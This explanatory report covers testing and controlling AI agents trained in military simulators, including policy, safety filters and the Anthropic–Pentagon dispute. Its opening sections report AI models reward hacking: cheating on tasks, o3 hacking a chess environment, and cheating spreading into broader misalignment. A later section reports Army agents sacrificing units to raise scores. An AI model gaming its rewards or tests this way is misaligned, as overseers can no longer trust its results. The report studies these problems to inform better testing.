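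How often models cheat seems to depend a lot on opportunity. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on general tasks but in more than 30 per cent on research engineering tasks. It also cites a result closer to wargaming, in which OpenAI's older o3 model hacked its chess environment in 88 per cent of runs against a stronger opponent. In another set of tests, closing off opportunities to cheat reduced cheating by 87.7 per cent.

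Closing a loophole doesn't undo what a model has already learned from exploiting it, so it matters whether the cheating spreads. Domingues and colleagues cite two studies from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues and by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that learned to cheat became misaligned more broadly. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of cheating at harmless tasks, while MacDiarmid and colleagues used the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use on their products. The second study is closer to a wargame with a faulty score, because its models learned from a reward.

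A model can also pick up cheating without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), some agents saw a record in which an earlier cheat had been accepted. When they got a second problem with an empty record, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated, but with about 84 agents in a group, the difference from 32 per cent could easily be due to chance. Starting a new conversation therefore removed most of the habit, but it wouldn't remove a habit stored in the model's weights.

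No one seems to have published results from training a general model in a military simulator and then testing its behaviour elsewhere. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), the comparison with human experts that Payne cites, tested existing models, as did the other experiments on escalation.

The missing experiment should be feasible. Domingues and colleagues built their benchmark so that others can add datasets. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same wargame, rewarding some for winning by any means and others only for winning within the rules of engagement, and compare both with the original. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a second test, because its hard tasks in mathematics, coding and other fields also offer chances to cheat. If the copies rewarded for winning by any means cheated more on those tasks, the habit would have spread beyond the wargame.

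### Why narrow controllers are different

Most of the agents that have learned in combat simulators aren't language models. Falco's outputs were stick, rudder and throttle commands. The OpSim commander chose from 12 actions, such as halting, turning towards the goal or firing. Such a policy can't write a false report, copy itself or break into a computer, because it can only issue commands like these. It may have learned to win by any means, but it can't act on that outside its cockpit or battle. The spread of habits beyond the simulator is therefore a much smaller worry for specialised controllers than for general models.

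Faults in the simulator still matter for a controller, perhaps more, since its output may go straight to a weapon. The Army researchers found that their agents would sacrifice units whenever this raised the final score, which a human commander might not accept. The researchers added penalties for losses but found them hard to balance against the other goals.

The two kinds of agent can also work together, with a language model choosing the objectives and narrow controllers carrying them out. The controllers' limits don't apply to the language model. If it can also send messages or run programs, a habit it learned in a wargame could affect what it does outside the game.

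## Testing the simulator and the agent

Testers have to check separately whether the simulator is accurate enough for its purpose and whether the agent behaves acceptably in it. An agent that passes every test in an inaccurate simulator may still fail in a real aircraft. An error in the simulator let the US Army's agent send armoured vehicles across impassable terrain. The Army's agents also sacrificed units to raise the final score, but in that case the simulator may have been accurate and the problem was the agents' behaviour.

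### Verification, validation and accreditation

*DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) sets the US Department of Defense's rules for checking simulators. Verification checks that the software matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately the simulator represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation officially certifies that the simulator is acceptable for that use.

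In the hexagon game, the designer might specify that the gun beside the road destroys a passing unit 60 per cent of the time. Testers would verify this by running the game many times and counting the losses, and validate it by comparing the figure with records of the real gun. If the records showed 50 per cent, an instructor who wants lieutenants to scout a road before using it could accept the error, because the lesson stays the same. But the error could teach an agent to avoid the road, which is the better route at 50 per cent. An official could reasonably accredit the game for the lieutenants and reject it for the agent.

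The instruction also assigns responsibility for accuracy. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on how simulators represent foreign forces, and each service has the final say on how they represent its own. An agent that trains against simulated Chinese ships depends on what American intelligence knows about those ships. If the estimate of a missile's range were wrong, the agent would learn tactics based on that error.

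### Why a pilots' simulator may not suit an agent

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) applies when simulated results replace live data in a weapon's operational tests, which check whether it works in realistic conditions. Because a simulation may be valid under some conditions and not others, the manual requires testers to validate it for the range of conditions in which they will use it, and to review it again before using it for another purpose.

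A pilot training in a simulator follows safety rules and flies much as he would in a real aircraft. A learning agent may do neither, so it may use parts of the simulator that pilots rarely do. Checking those parts against recordings of ordinary training flights would be difficult, because the recordings would contain few examples of tactics like Falco's head-on attacks.

The agent may also exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator is wrong in one situation out of a thousand, a human pilot may never encounter the error, but an agent that benefits from it can learn to produce that situation in every fight. A simulator that is accurate on average can therefore be badly wrong in the situations a trained agent produces.

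Testers could record the speeds, angles and distances that the trained agent reaches and check how many of them the live data cover. Where data are missing, the manual allows testers to extrapolate from physical laws if they understand the simulation's limits and estimate the uncertainty. Physical laws are more helpful for extending a model of drag than for predicting an enemy commander's decisions. In some cases, the lack of live data may prevent accreditation.

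The manual also forbids validating a simulation with data that helped to build it. This is awkward for a programme like the X-62A's, which feeds flight data back into its simulator, because data used to correct the simulator can't also be independent evidence that it is accurate. When flights are scarce, engineers may have to choose whether to use the data to improve the simulator or to validate it.

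### What 10,000 runs without a failure show

Suppose the simulator has passed its checks and the agent completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. A higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely. Solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

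The approximation works well when n is large. These are the exact bounds, rounded:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Kohler reported 21 X-62A test flights in the programme's first dogfighting campaign. Even if all 21 had been identical and free of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be more than 400 times as high as after 10,000 failure-free simulated runs. Matching the simulated bound would take 10,000 failure-free flights, or about 400 years at the campaign's pace of 21 flights in roughly ten months.

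However, the flights weren't identical, because the software kept changing, and the claim that nobody had to switch off the AI covers only the dogfights. If the final version flew only once, that flight would be consistent with almost any failure rate. The 13 per cent is therefore an illustration, not an estimate of the X-62A's reliability.

Another weakness of the 0.03 per cent bound is that it applies only to the simulated world. Suppose 5 per cent of real missions involve a kind of jamming that the simulator leaves out, and the agent fails in half of those. Its real failure rate is then at least 2.5 per cent, more than 80 times the bound. A million simulated runs without a failure would lower the bound to 0.0003 per cent but would not reveal the problem. The manual on simulation likewise explains that more samples reduce random error but not a constant error in the model.

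The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the missions the agent will fly. An enemy will look for conditions in which the agent fails and try to create them. Random trials work well for estimating how often an agent fails in ordinary conditions, but testers also need opponents that try to make it fail, like the attacker that exposed the weaknesses of the cyber defender KEEP.

Running 10,000 trials may take weeks. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), some autonomous systems' software works properly only in real time, so speeding up the simulation can make it less realistic. At real speed, 10,000 five-minute fights would take one machine about 35 days. Running many machines in parallel would solve this if the software can run on ordinary computers.

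The guidebook recommends simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against using it as a replacement. More live flights would help. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that test safety rules should account for the different risk to human life when a vehicle has no crew, which could allow more of these flights. A crash would still be expensive and could hurt someone on the ground, but testers could reasonably accept risks they wouldn't take with a pilot aboard.

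### A testing manual that leaves out these agents

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (December 2024) sets out how to test AI-enabled weapons and other systems in realistic conditions. As issued, it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, including language models, so it doesn't cover most agents trained in military simulators or the language models that play wargames. The department says it will update the manual when test procedures for these kinds of AI mature. The Pentagon's general test rules still cover the equipment that the agents and models control, but testers lack a settled method designed for the agents and models themselves.

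The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, such as labelled pictures of tanks. Testers can hold back some pictures from training and count how many the system labels correctly. An agent's actions change what it sees next, so no fixed set of examples can test it in the same way.

The manual requires an independent set of test data that the developers never see, and this part of its approach would still transfer. For an agent, the equivalent would be unfamiliar scenarios and opponents that the testers keep secret. Black and Darken's hybrid commander would not have met that standard, because it seems to have been tested on the ten starting positions it practised on.

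The guidebook, which is advisory, covers learned agents that control physical machines. It suggests certifying a system for one task at a time, much as a trainee pilot qualifies step by step. For example, an agent might be allowed to intercept uncrewed targets before it is considered for dogfighting near a crewed aircraft.

That approach fails if people use the system for tasks it wasn't tested on. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings. Crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. They could adjust their technique, but an agent given a new task may have no relevant experience, so its testers would have to repeat much of their work.

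Agents that keep learning after deployment are even harder to test, because a test result applies only to the version tested. The guidebook warns that such an agent could lose skills it rarely needs. For example, an aircraft that spends a year on patrol might get worse at evading missiles without anyone noticing. Freezing the policy before the test and testing every update avoids this, but the agent adapts more slowly.

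### How a run-time safety filter works

Testing can't cover every situation. According to the guidebook, the possible combinations of weather, terrain, threats and other conditions could number in the billions or trillions. Engineers can add a run-time safety filter as a second layer of protection. It checks the agent's commands during flight and changes any that would break a limit. The filter works without information about why the agent gave a command.

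Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, designed a filter to keep an aircraft away from other aircraft and behind a geofence, an invisible boundary that it must not cross. The basic rule is that the distance h to the boundary may not shrink too fast:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

If α is 0.1 per second, the aircraft may approach at up to 100 metres per second from 1,000 metres away, but at only 10 metres per second from 100 metres away. A fighter can't fly that slowly, so it has to turn. The filter searches for the smallest change to the agent's command that satisfies the rule. Molnar and colleagues tested the filter only in simulation.

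Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter called Guardrails that has flown on the X-62A. It continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees. If the predicted path stays well inside all the limits, the pilot keeps full control. As the margin shrinks, Guardrails mixes in more of the backup manoeuvre:

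u = (1 − λ)u₁ + λu₂

λ = e^(−βm)

Here u₁ is the pilot's command, u₂ is the command for the backup manoeuvre, m is the smallest predicted margin and β sets how late the filter intervenes. The second formula applies when m is zero or more. If β is 1, a margin of 3 gives the backup manoeuvre 5 per cent of the control, a margin of 0.7 gives it about half, and a margin of 0 gives it full control. If the pilot commands 4 g and the backup manoeuvre needs 2 g, an even split produces 3 g.

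The filter has to act early because fighters need a lot of room to turn. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, a level turn has a radius of about 2.4 kilometres. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary has to start rolling into the turn a little more than that distance away.

### The September 2024 flights

Guardrails flew on the X-62A five times between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot gave the commands and tried to break the limits. In separate tests, Guardrails had to keep the load on the aircraft between 0.2 and 4 g, keep its altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and stop the aircraft from crossing a geofence. Other tests combined these limits.

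Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points. In one, the pilot kept trying to bank towards the geofence for about half a minute while the aircraft flew alongside it. When the pilot turned away, Guardrails returned control to the pilot.

Two problems occurred despite the 14 out of 14 record. The measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's controls respond in more complicated ways than the filter's model assumes. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near an altitude limit as control shifted between the pilot and the filter. Wider margins or a stronger filter could probably fix both problems, but would give the pilot less freedom near the limits.

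If the 14 tests were independent trials of the same kind, then by the earlier calculation for clean records they would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as 19 per cent. Singletary is also the chief executive of 3Laws, which develops safety software for robots, so an independent test would be valuable. Even so, these flights are much better evidence than a simulation, because the filter worked on a real fighter even though its simplified model of the aircraft ignores wind.

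The 14 tests provide less evidence about AI pilots. In principle the filter can treat an agent's commands just like a person's, but an agent may change its commands many times a second and push against a limit for longer than any test pilot would. If the agent trained without the filter, the aircraft would suddenly stop following its commands when the filter intervened. An agent trained with the filter might learn to rely on it, perhaps by diving at the altitude floor because the filter always pulled it out. The obvious next step is to repeat the tests with an agent in control, including one trained to try to break the limits.

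### What a filter can't judge

A filter can enforce a limit that engineers can calculate from the aircraft's measurements, such as a limit on altitude, load, speed, distance from a boundary, or distance from another aircraft that the sensors detect. Defining the boundary of safe behaviour when many such conditions interact, and checking it in real time, is a significant challenge, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook.

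A filter can't determine whether a target is lawful. Lawfulness depends on what the target is, which civilians are nearby, and whether the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No instrument on the aircraft measures these things. Another AI system could estimate whether a vehicle is a tank or a bus, but the filter would then be only as reliable as that estimate.

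Engineers can turn some human decisions into limits, such as a filter that could block any weapon release outside an approved area, after a set time or without a person's consent. These limits are useful, but someone still has to choose the area and decide whether to consent. If the enemy feeds the aircraft a false position, the filter will enforce the boundary in the wrong place.

Even a limit that works as intended can be harmful in combat. A level turn is a sensible way to avoid crossing a geofence on a test range, but it could make the aircraft an easy target for a missile. An altitude floor might stop the aircraft from diving behind a hill. Commanders would have to decide which limits to relax in war, and each change would need its own tests.

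### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy on autonomous weapons is in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, described here as of January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean approving every shot.

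Testing has to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. An opponent that follows a fixed script would be a poor test of this. The weapon also has to keep each engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request an operator's input. A safety filter could help, since time and area are limits it can calculate.

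Testers have to recheck a system's safety features after the system changes. This could be a lot of work for learned agents, because retraining can change every weight in a policy, so a small improvement in one manoeuvre might affect any of the others. Automated tests in a simulator are probably the only affordable way to check so much so often, which makes the simulator's accuracy even more important.

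Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before they enter service. Some are exempt, including certain human-supervised defences against fast or massed attacks. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities, so an agent trained in a cyber range wouldn't go through this process, however much damage it could do.

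### The 2025 cuts to the test office

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the people who buy them. It also issued the manuals on testing AI and on validating simulations. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size.

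Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that the law didn't require, and expected the change to save about $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected that such a small staff might not be able to oversee important programmes properly.

The argument about redundancy has some merit, because the military services have their own test agencies, which accredit the simulators for operational tests under the Department of Defense's manual on simulation. But for programmes on its oversight list, the central office approves the plan for using simulation, reviews the validation plans and analyses the results independently. It also decides whether a programme may use a simulator that is not yet accredited. With fewer people, it will probably have to examine fewer programmes or examine them less closely.

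The staff reduction comes at a particularly bad time for testing learned agents. The same office had promised to extend its AI manual to reinforcement learning and generative AI once the methods were ready, but it now has about half its former staff. Other parts of the Pentagon can also develop methods, as the guidebook shows, but the guidebook is only advice.

### Britain's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI across the ministry, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. JSP 936 requires teams to assess ethical risks as well as safety, and to keep testing and reviewing a system throughout its life. Defence organisations must also appoint senior officers responsible for their use of AI.

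The difference in scope matters most for language models that advise commanders. Directive 3000.09 doesn't treat a model that only drafts plans as a weapon, the US manual on testing AI excludes generative AI, and the guidebook excludes decision aids that don't physically act. JSP 936 would still require a risk assessment and a responsible officer for such a model.

The American directive is more specific about weapons, because it sets out which officials must approve them and when. JSP 936 covers so many kinds of system that each team has to work out what adequate testing means for its own system. A British team training an AI to fly a fighter would still have to decide how many simulated runs and real flights to require, and how closely the simulator has to match the aircraft.

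## Who controls the simulators and the agents

A team that tests an agent needs the simulator, the threat data and the trained weights, and it may not own any of them. Several organisations usually share control of a military agent, and each has power over a different part:

| Part | Who usually holds it | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's code | Government, defence contractor or game company | Fix faults, add features, decide who gets a copy |
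| Scenarios and threat data | Government, often with contractors' help | Choose the enemy the agent learns to fight |
| Computers | Cloud company, contractor or government | Limit or stop training |
| Trained weights | The company or laboratory that trained the agent | Copy, retrain or withdraw the agent |
| Decision to use the agent | Armed force | Send it into operations, within the law and the contract |

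### Who holds each part

The US government owns AFSIM but pays companies to develop it. Defense Daily lists contracts with Radiance Technologies, Stellar Science and Infinity Labs. According to EnvZone, a site that republishes contract notices, the work runs until February 2030 and includes building a community of users and developers. Radiance's entry in USAspending, the government's spending database, shows a ceiling of $85 million, though the Air Force committed less than $1 million at the start.

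The Air Force owns AFSIM's code, so it can replace a company that does poor work. That helps only if people outside the company understand the code, and after four years the contractors' engineers may know it better than anyone in the government.

The Marine Corps' Mindgame tournament uses Command Professional Edition, a commercial game published by Slitherine. The Marines can run the game, but they depend on Slitherine for changes to the code and on Strategy Robot for the AI opponent. Harper adds that players will get a review tool built on a language model, so a third company may also be involved.

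The Defense Intelligence Agency rules on threat data. However, *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn’t Ready*, from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the Pentagon outsources much of the thinking behind its wargames to contractors and federally funded research centres.

The military rents many of its computers. Defense Acquisition's *Cloud, Cyber, and AI Capabilities* describes plans for a marketplace where Pentagon organisations could buy approved cloud services from many vendors. The Pentagon also wants its own machines, and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* covers its request for fiscal year 2027. The request doesn't specify who would run the machines or how to divide the money.

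The company that trains an agent normally keeps the agent's weights unless the contract requires it to hand them over. An armed force with a copy can keep using the agent if the company goes bankrupt, but would also need the simulator, the reward function and the training code to improve it.

AI laboratories build the language models, and the military usually licenses them. In *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief told Congress that the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to put AI on its Secret and Top Secret networks. Having several suppliers makes it easier to drop one, but the replacement model would need new tests because it may behave differently in the same role.

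Commanders decide whether to use an agent in operations, but a supplier's terms may forbid some uses. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), Senator Elissa Slotkin told Pentagon officials that they had to manage their relationships with suppliers and win, even though they didn't control what happened inside the companies.

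### The January 2026 strategy and Ender's Foundry

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon has also called itself since September 2025, set out its AI strategy in a six-page memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 9 January. It created seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Develop agents for managing battles and supporting decisions |
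| Ender's Foundry | Speed up AI-enabled simulation and its links to development and operations |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons faster |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more active and its results easier to interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Give three million personnel access to leading AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | Work out how to build and deploy agents for office work |

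Each project has a single accountable leader and a sponsoring organisation. The leaders demonstrate progress every month to the deputy secretary and Michael. Users were to give a first demonstration within six months, by 9 July 2026. Hegseth also gave the Pentagon's AI office 30 days to define measures of how fast the projects deploy AI, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

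The memo describes Ender's Foundry in one sentence, which mentions "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops" but doesn't define them. The department repeated the sentence in its press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. The quoted phrase probably means that developers and combat units will use simulator results, and that their experience will help correct the simulators. The name Ender's Foundry seems to come from the novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy wins what he thinks is a training simulation and then learns that he was commanding a real fleet.

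By late November 2026, there was little public information about what Ender's Foundry had funded or delivered. The website of the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, lists Andrew Mapes as overseeing all seven projects, but that doesn't identify who leads Ender's Foundry. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* refers to what "already exists" through Ender's Foundry without describing it. By contrast, Michael told Congress in May that GenAI.mil had attracted 1.4 million users in five months. The strategy has a classified annex, and some of the simulation work may also be classified, so the lack of public results isn't good evidence that nothing has happened.

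Other simulation projects are easier to find, but nothing public ties them to Ender's Foundry. The AFSIM contract dates from December 2025, before the strategy. DVIDS's *PEO STRI Awards Contract for Army’s Next Generation Constructive Core Simulation Software* reports that the Army chose the company Battle Road to develop the engine of its next simulation for training large headquarters. Both projects fit the strategy's aims, but that alone is not a reason to credit the strategy with them.

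The strategy's general orders may matter more for simulators than its sentence on Ender's Foundry. The AI office can order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and anyone who refuses has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael. Engineers could therefore get combat records and threat data for a simulator much sooner. Hegseth also ordered a review of funding for exercises and experiments that don't make meaningful use of AI, which gives the people who run wargames a strong reason to include AI.

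Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The Pentagon's manuals on simulation and AI testing are its own policy, so in principle the board could waive parts of them, though not the operational tests that Congress requires.

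### How a simulator becomes part of a weapon

In a hypothetical example, an enemy uses a new jammer on Monday and a unit loses most of its drones. Engineers study the recordings and add the jammer to their simulator overnight. The agent that controls the drones trains against it on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the unit loads the new weights into its remaining drones. If the engineers estimated the jammer's range at 5 kilometres and it is actually 8, the drones may fly into the jamming on Thursday.

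The same error in a pilot's simulator would mislead the pilot about the jammer, but an experienced pilot might notice in flight and turn back. An agent trained only on jamming within 5 kilometres may not respond correctly to jamming from farther away. The simulator is therefore part of the process that makes the weapon, and an error in it can put the same defect in every copy.

This changes who can influence how a weapon behaves. A contractor who edits a jammer's range in the simulator's database may see this as maintaining training software, but the edit changes how armed drones trained in the simulator behave. An enemy might also run its jammer at low power for a few days so that engineers underestimate its range.

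Frequent updates are also hard to test. If the agent changed every week and each version needed 10,000 five-minute runs at real speed, the simulated tests would need about five machines running all year, which is affordable. But nobody could fly enough real missions to check 52 versions a year, so most versions would go into service tested mainly in the simulator used to train them.

The loop is useful because combat data can correct a simulator's mistakes much faster than peacetime research can. A simulator that only suggests tactics for people to examine and choose from remains a planning or training tool. If a weapon is updated with what an agent learned in the simulator, the simulator becomes part of that weapon, and the Pentagon could reasonably require it to be accredited for that use before the first update.

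### Vendor lock-in and data rights

The Air Force said in its 2025 request for wargaming technology that it couldn't answer critical questions about capabilities and courses of action because of "disconnected, outdated, and vendor-locked tools", DefenseScoop reports. A customer is locked in when switching suppliers would cost too much or take too long. The Air Force wanted modular software that could connect to AFSIM and other approved simulators.

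The Pentagon doesn't know how much its wargaming depends on contractors. ARI's *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026) points out that the department doesn't track its dependence on them. Counting the wargames and simulators that rely on a single company would be a cheap first step.

The problem is partly legal, because in US defence contracts the government's rights to software usually depend on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for everything, it can generally use, change and share the software as it likes. If the company paid, the government's rights are narrower, and for a commercial product it normally accepts much the same licence as other customers.

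Suppose a company builds a simulator with its own money, and the Air Force pays it to add a Chinese missile and train an agent. The Air Force may have full rights to the missile model but no right to give the simulator to a competitor that could retrain the agent more cheaply. A contract for a learned agent should specify who gets the weights, the reward, the training code and the records of training runs. The Army chose Battle Road in under three weeks, using a flexible type of agreement that lets the parties negotiate these rights. Purchases made that quickly may need particular care in negotiating them.

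Hegseth's strategy addresses some of this by requiring AI systems to have modular interfaces, documented well enough for another company to connect its software without the main contractor's help. ExecutiveGov describes MEAT, a Pentagon-funded project that takes a similar approach to building a reusable simulation environment.

Open interfaces are less useful for learned agents than for ordinary software, because an agent adapts to the simulator it trains in. For example, a cyber-attack agent trained by Saika and colleagues won far fewer games after it moved to another simulator. An armed force that switches simulators may therefore have to retrain its agents, whatever its contract permits.

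### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known conflict over control of military AI concerns a language model rather than a simulator. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

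The Pentagon wanted similar terms from all its AI suppliers, and Hegseth's strategy gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Talks with Anthropic failed, and on 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The declaration let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work.

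The Pentagon argues that it can't depend on a tool that might refuse to work during a mission. Michael defended the decision on CNBC on 20 November, in remarks that Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces. He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, the work that much of the Pentagon's supply chain does.

His description is much broader than the two objections in other accounts. The difference matters for simulators because a ban on fully autonomous weapons would still allow most wargaming and training, while a ban on weapons development could rule out any simulator that trains agents for weapons.

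Anthropic argues that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials from both parties' administrations supported its request for a new hearing. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it, and warned that it could discourage developers from adopting safeguards. CCIA, a technology industry association, criticises the uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

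In August, a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under one of the laws and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law.

The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the results differ partly because the laws differ. The appeals court accepted that the law in the California case requires a bad motive and didn't dispute that Anthropic had none. But the majority held that the other law requires no such motive, so a risk of unreliability was enough. The dissenting judge thought both laws require malicious intent. The difference between the laws can't fully explain the results, because the appeals court also rejected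 Anthropic's free speech argument.

As evidence of unreliability, the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and a statement by Anthropic that its terms didn't allow an operation under consideration. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after deployment.

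The point about training and updates could apply to almost any supplier of agents, including makers of artificial opponents for wargames. If the government held the weights and decided when to install each update, it would have less reason to worry about sudden changes. But it would still have a model that another organisation trained, with whatever refusals that training produced.

The dispute was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing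 wouldn't guarantee that Anthropic wins.

Freedom Bunker cites CNBC's report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Both sides can use this as evidence, because it suggests that Claude was useful and that the Pentagon had come to depend on a supplier whose terms it rejected.

### A central office, faster trials and new laws

ARI attributes the poor state of US wargaming to scattered data, a lack of trained staff and games that rarely change policy. It proposes a central office, with a "Wargaming Czar" who reports to the defence secretary. The office would digitise classified games, set standards for using AI, measure whether wargames work and publish an annual report on their lessons. In *Midway to Milliseconds*, ARI asks Congress to fund the office.

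Hegseth's strategy, by contrast, includes the principle "Competition > Centralized Planning", on the theory that small teams with clear measures of success learn faster than a central authority. Centralization is a reasonable worry about ARI's plan, since one office could impose a poor standard on everyone. But competing teams have little reason to share their data, which is the problem ARI most wants to solve. Neither of ARI's papers would give the office power to approve agents trained in simulators, so the plan would improve wargames more than it would improve control of the agents.

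Scale AI wants faster experimentation across the whole force, coordinated by a small group that sets common standards but doesn't run wargames itself. The company sells AI systems of this kind and would profit from a surge in their use. Its most important proposal, however, is that every major wargame that uses AI should compare staffs who have AI tools with staffs who don't, and this could also hurt its sales.

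These comparisons would need many staffs. If 50 per cent of staffs produced a good plan without AI and 70 per cent did with it, researchers would need about 90 staffs in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Even a wargame as large as Global 21 can't provide that many. Pooling results from several games would help only if they used the same measures, so the common standards Scale AI wants would have to come first. Scale AI also wants the Pentagon's operational test office to share responsibility for standards, although that office has been much smaller since the 2025 cuts.

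Some experts doubt that more AI means better wargames. William Marcellino fears that AI is erasing the distinction between wargaming and simulation, according to Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?*. A game in which AI makes the decisions may reveal little about how people would decide. In *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, links open-ended stakes to the models' tendency to escalate. A military force that ran thousands of games with such models could build this tendency into its plans.

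Congress can set rules that the Pentagon's waiver board can't remove, usually through the annual defence acts. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for programme managers, Courtney contrasts the strategy's demand for wartime speed with binding provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026. But the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* also lists an alternative route for testing new capabilities, which could be faster than the usual one.

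At a panel summarised by the Reagan Foundation (2026), Senators Banks and Gallego agreed that Congress should write a clear legal framework for AI. Gallego wanted standards for where AI may be used in the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it. He also warned that the best companies would refuse to work with a heavy-handed government. A clear legal framework could have settled much of the Anthropic dispute in advance, because Congress would have set the limits instead of a company or a defence secretary.

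### What international rules cover

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems that are only for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so an agent trained only for a fighter jet is exempt whether a private company or a defence ministry develops it. If a company sells the same AI opponent to an army and to hobbyists, the Act can apply, though it places few duties on games.

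Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty on conventional weapons. The current group was due to finish its work by the end of 2026. Any rules from these talks would affect simulators only indirectly, by limiting what a state may do with the agents it trains in them. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on military AI more broadly.

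The Netherlands and South Korea started another series of talks, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The 2023 summit in The Hague produced a call to action and the 2024 summit in Seoul a blueprint, both voluntary. China attended the Seoul summit but didn't endorse the blueprint. The summits cover more than weapons, including AI that helps commanders make decisions, so they are more relevant to wargames than the talks in Geneva.

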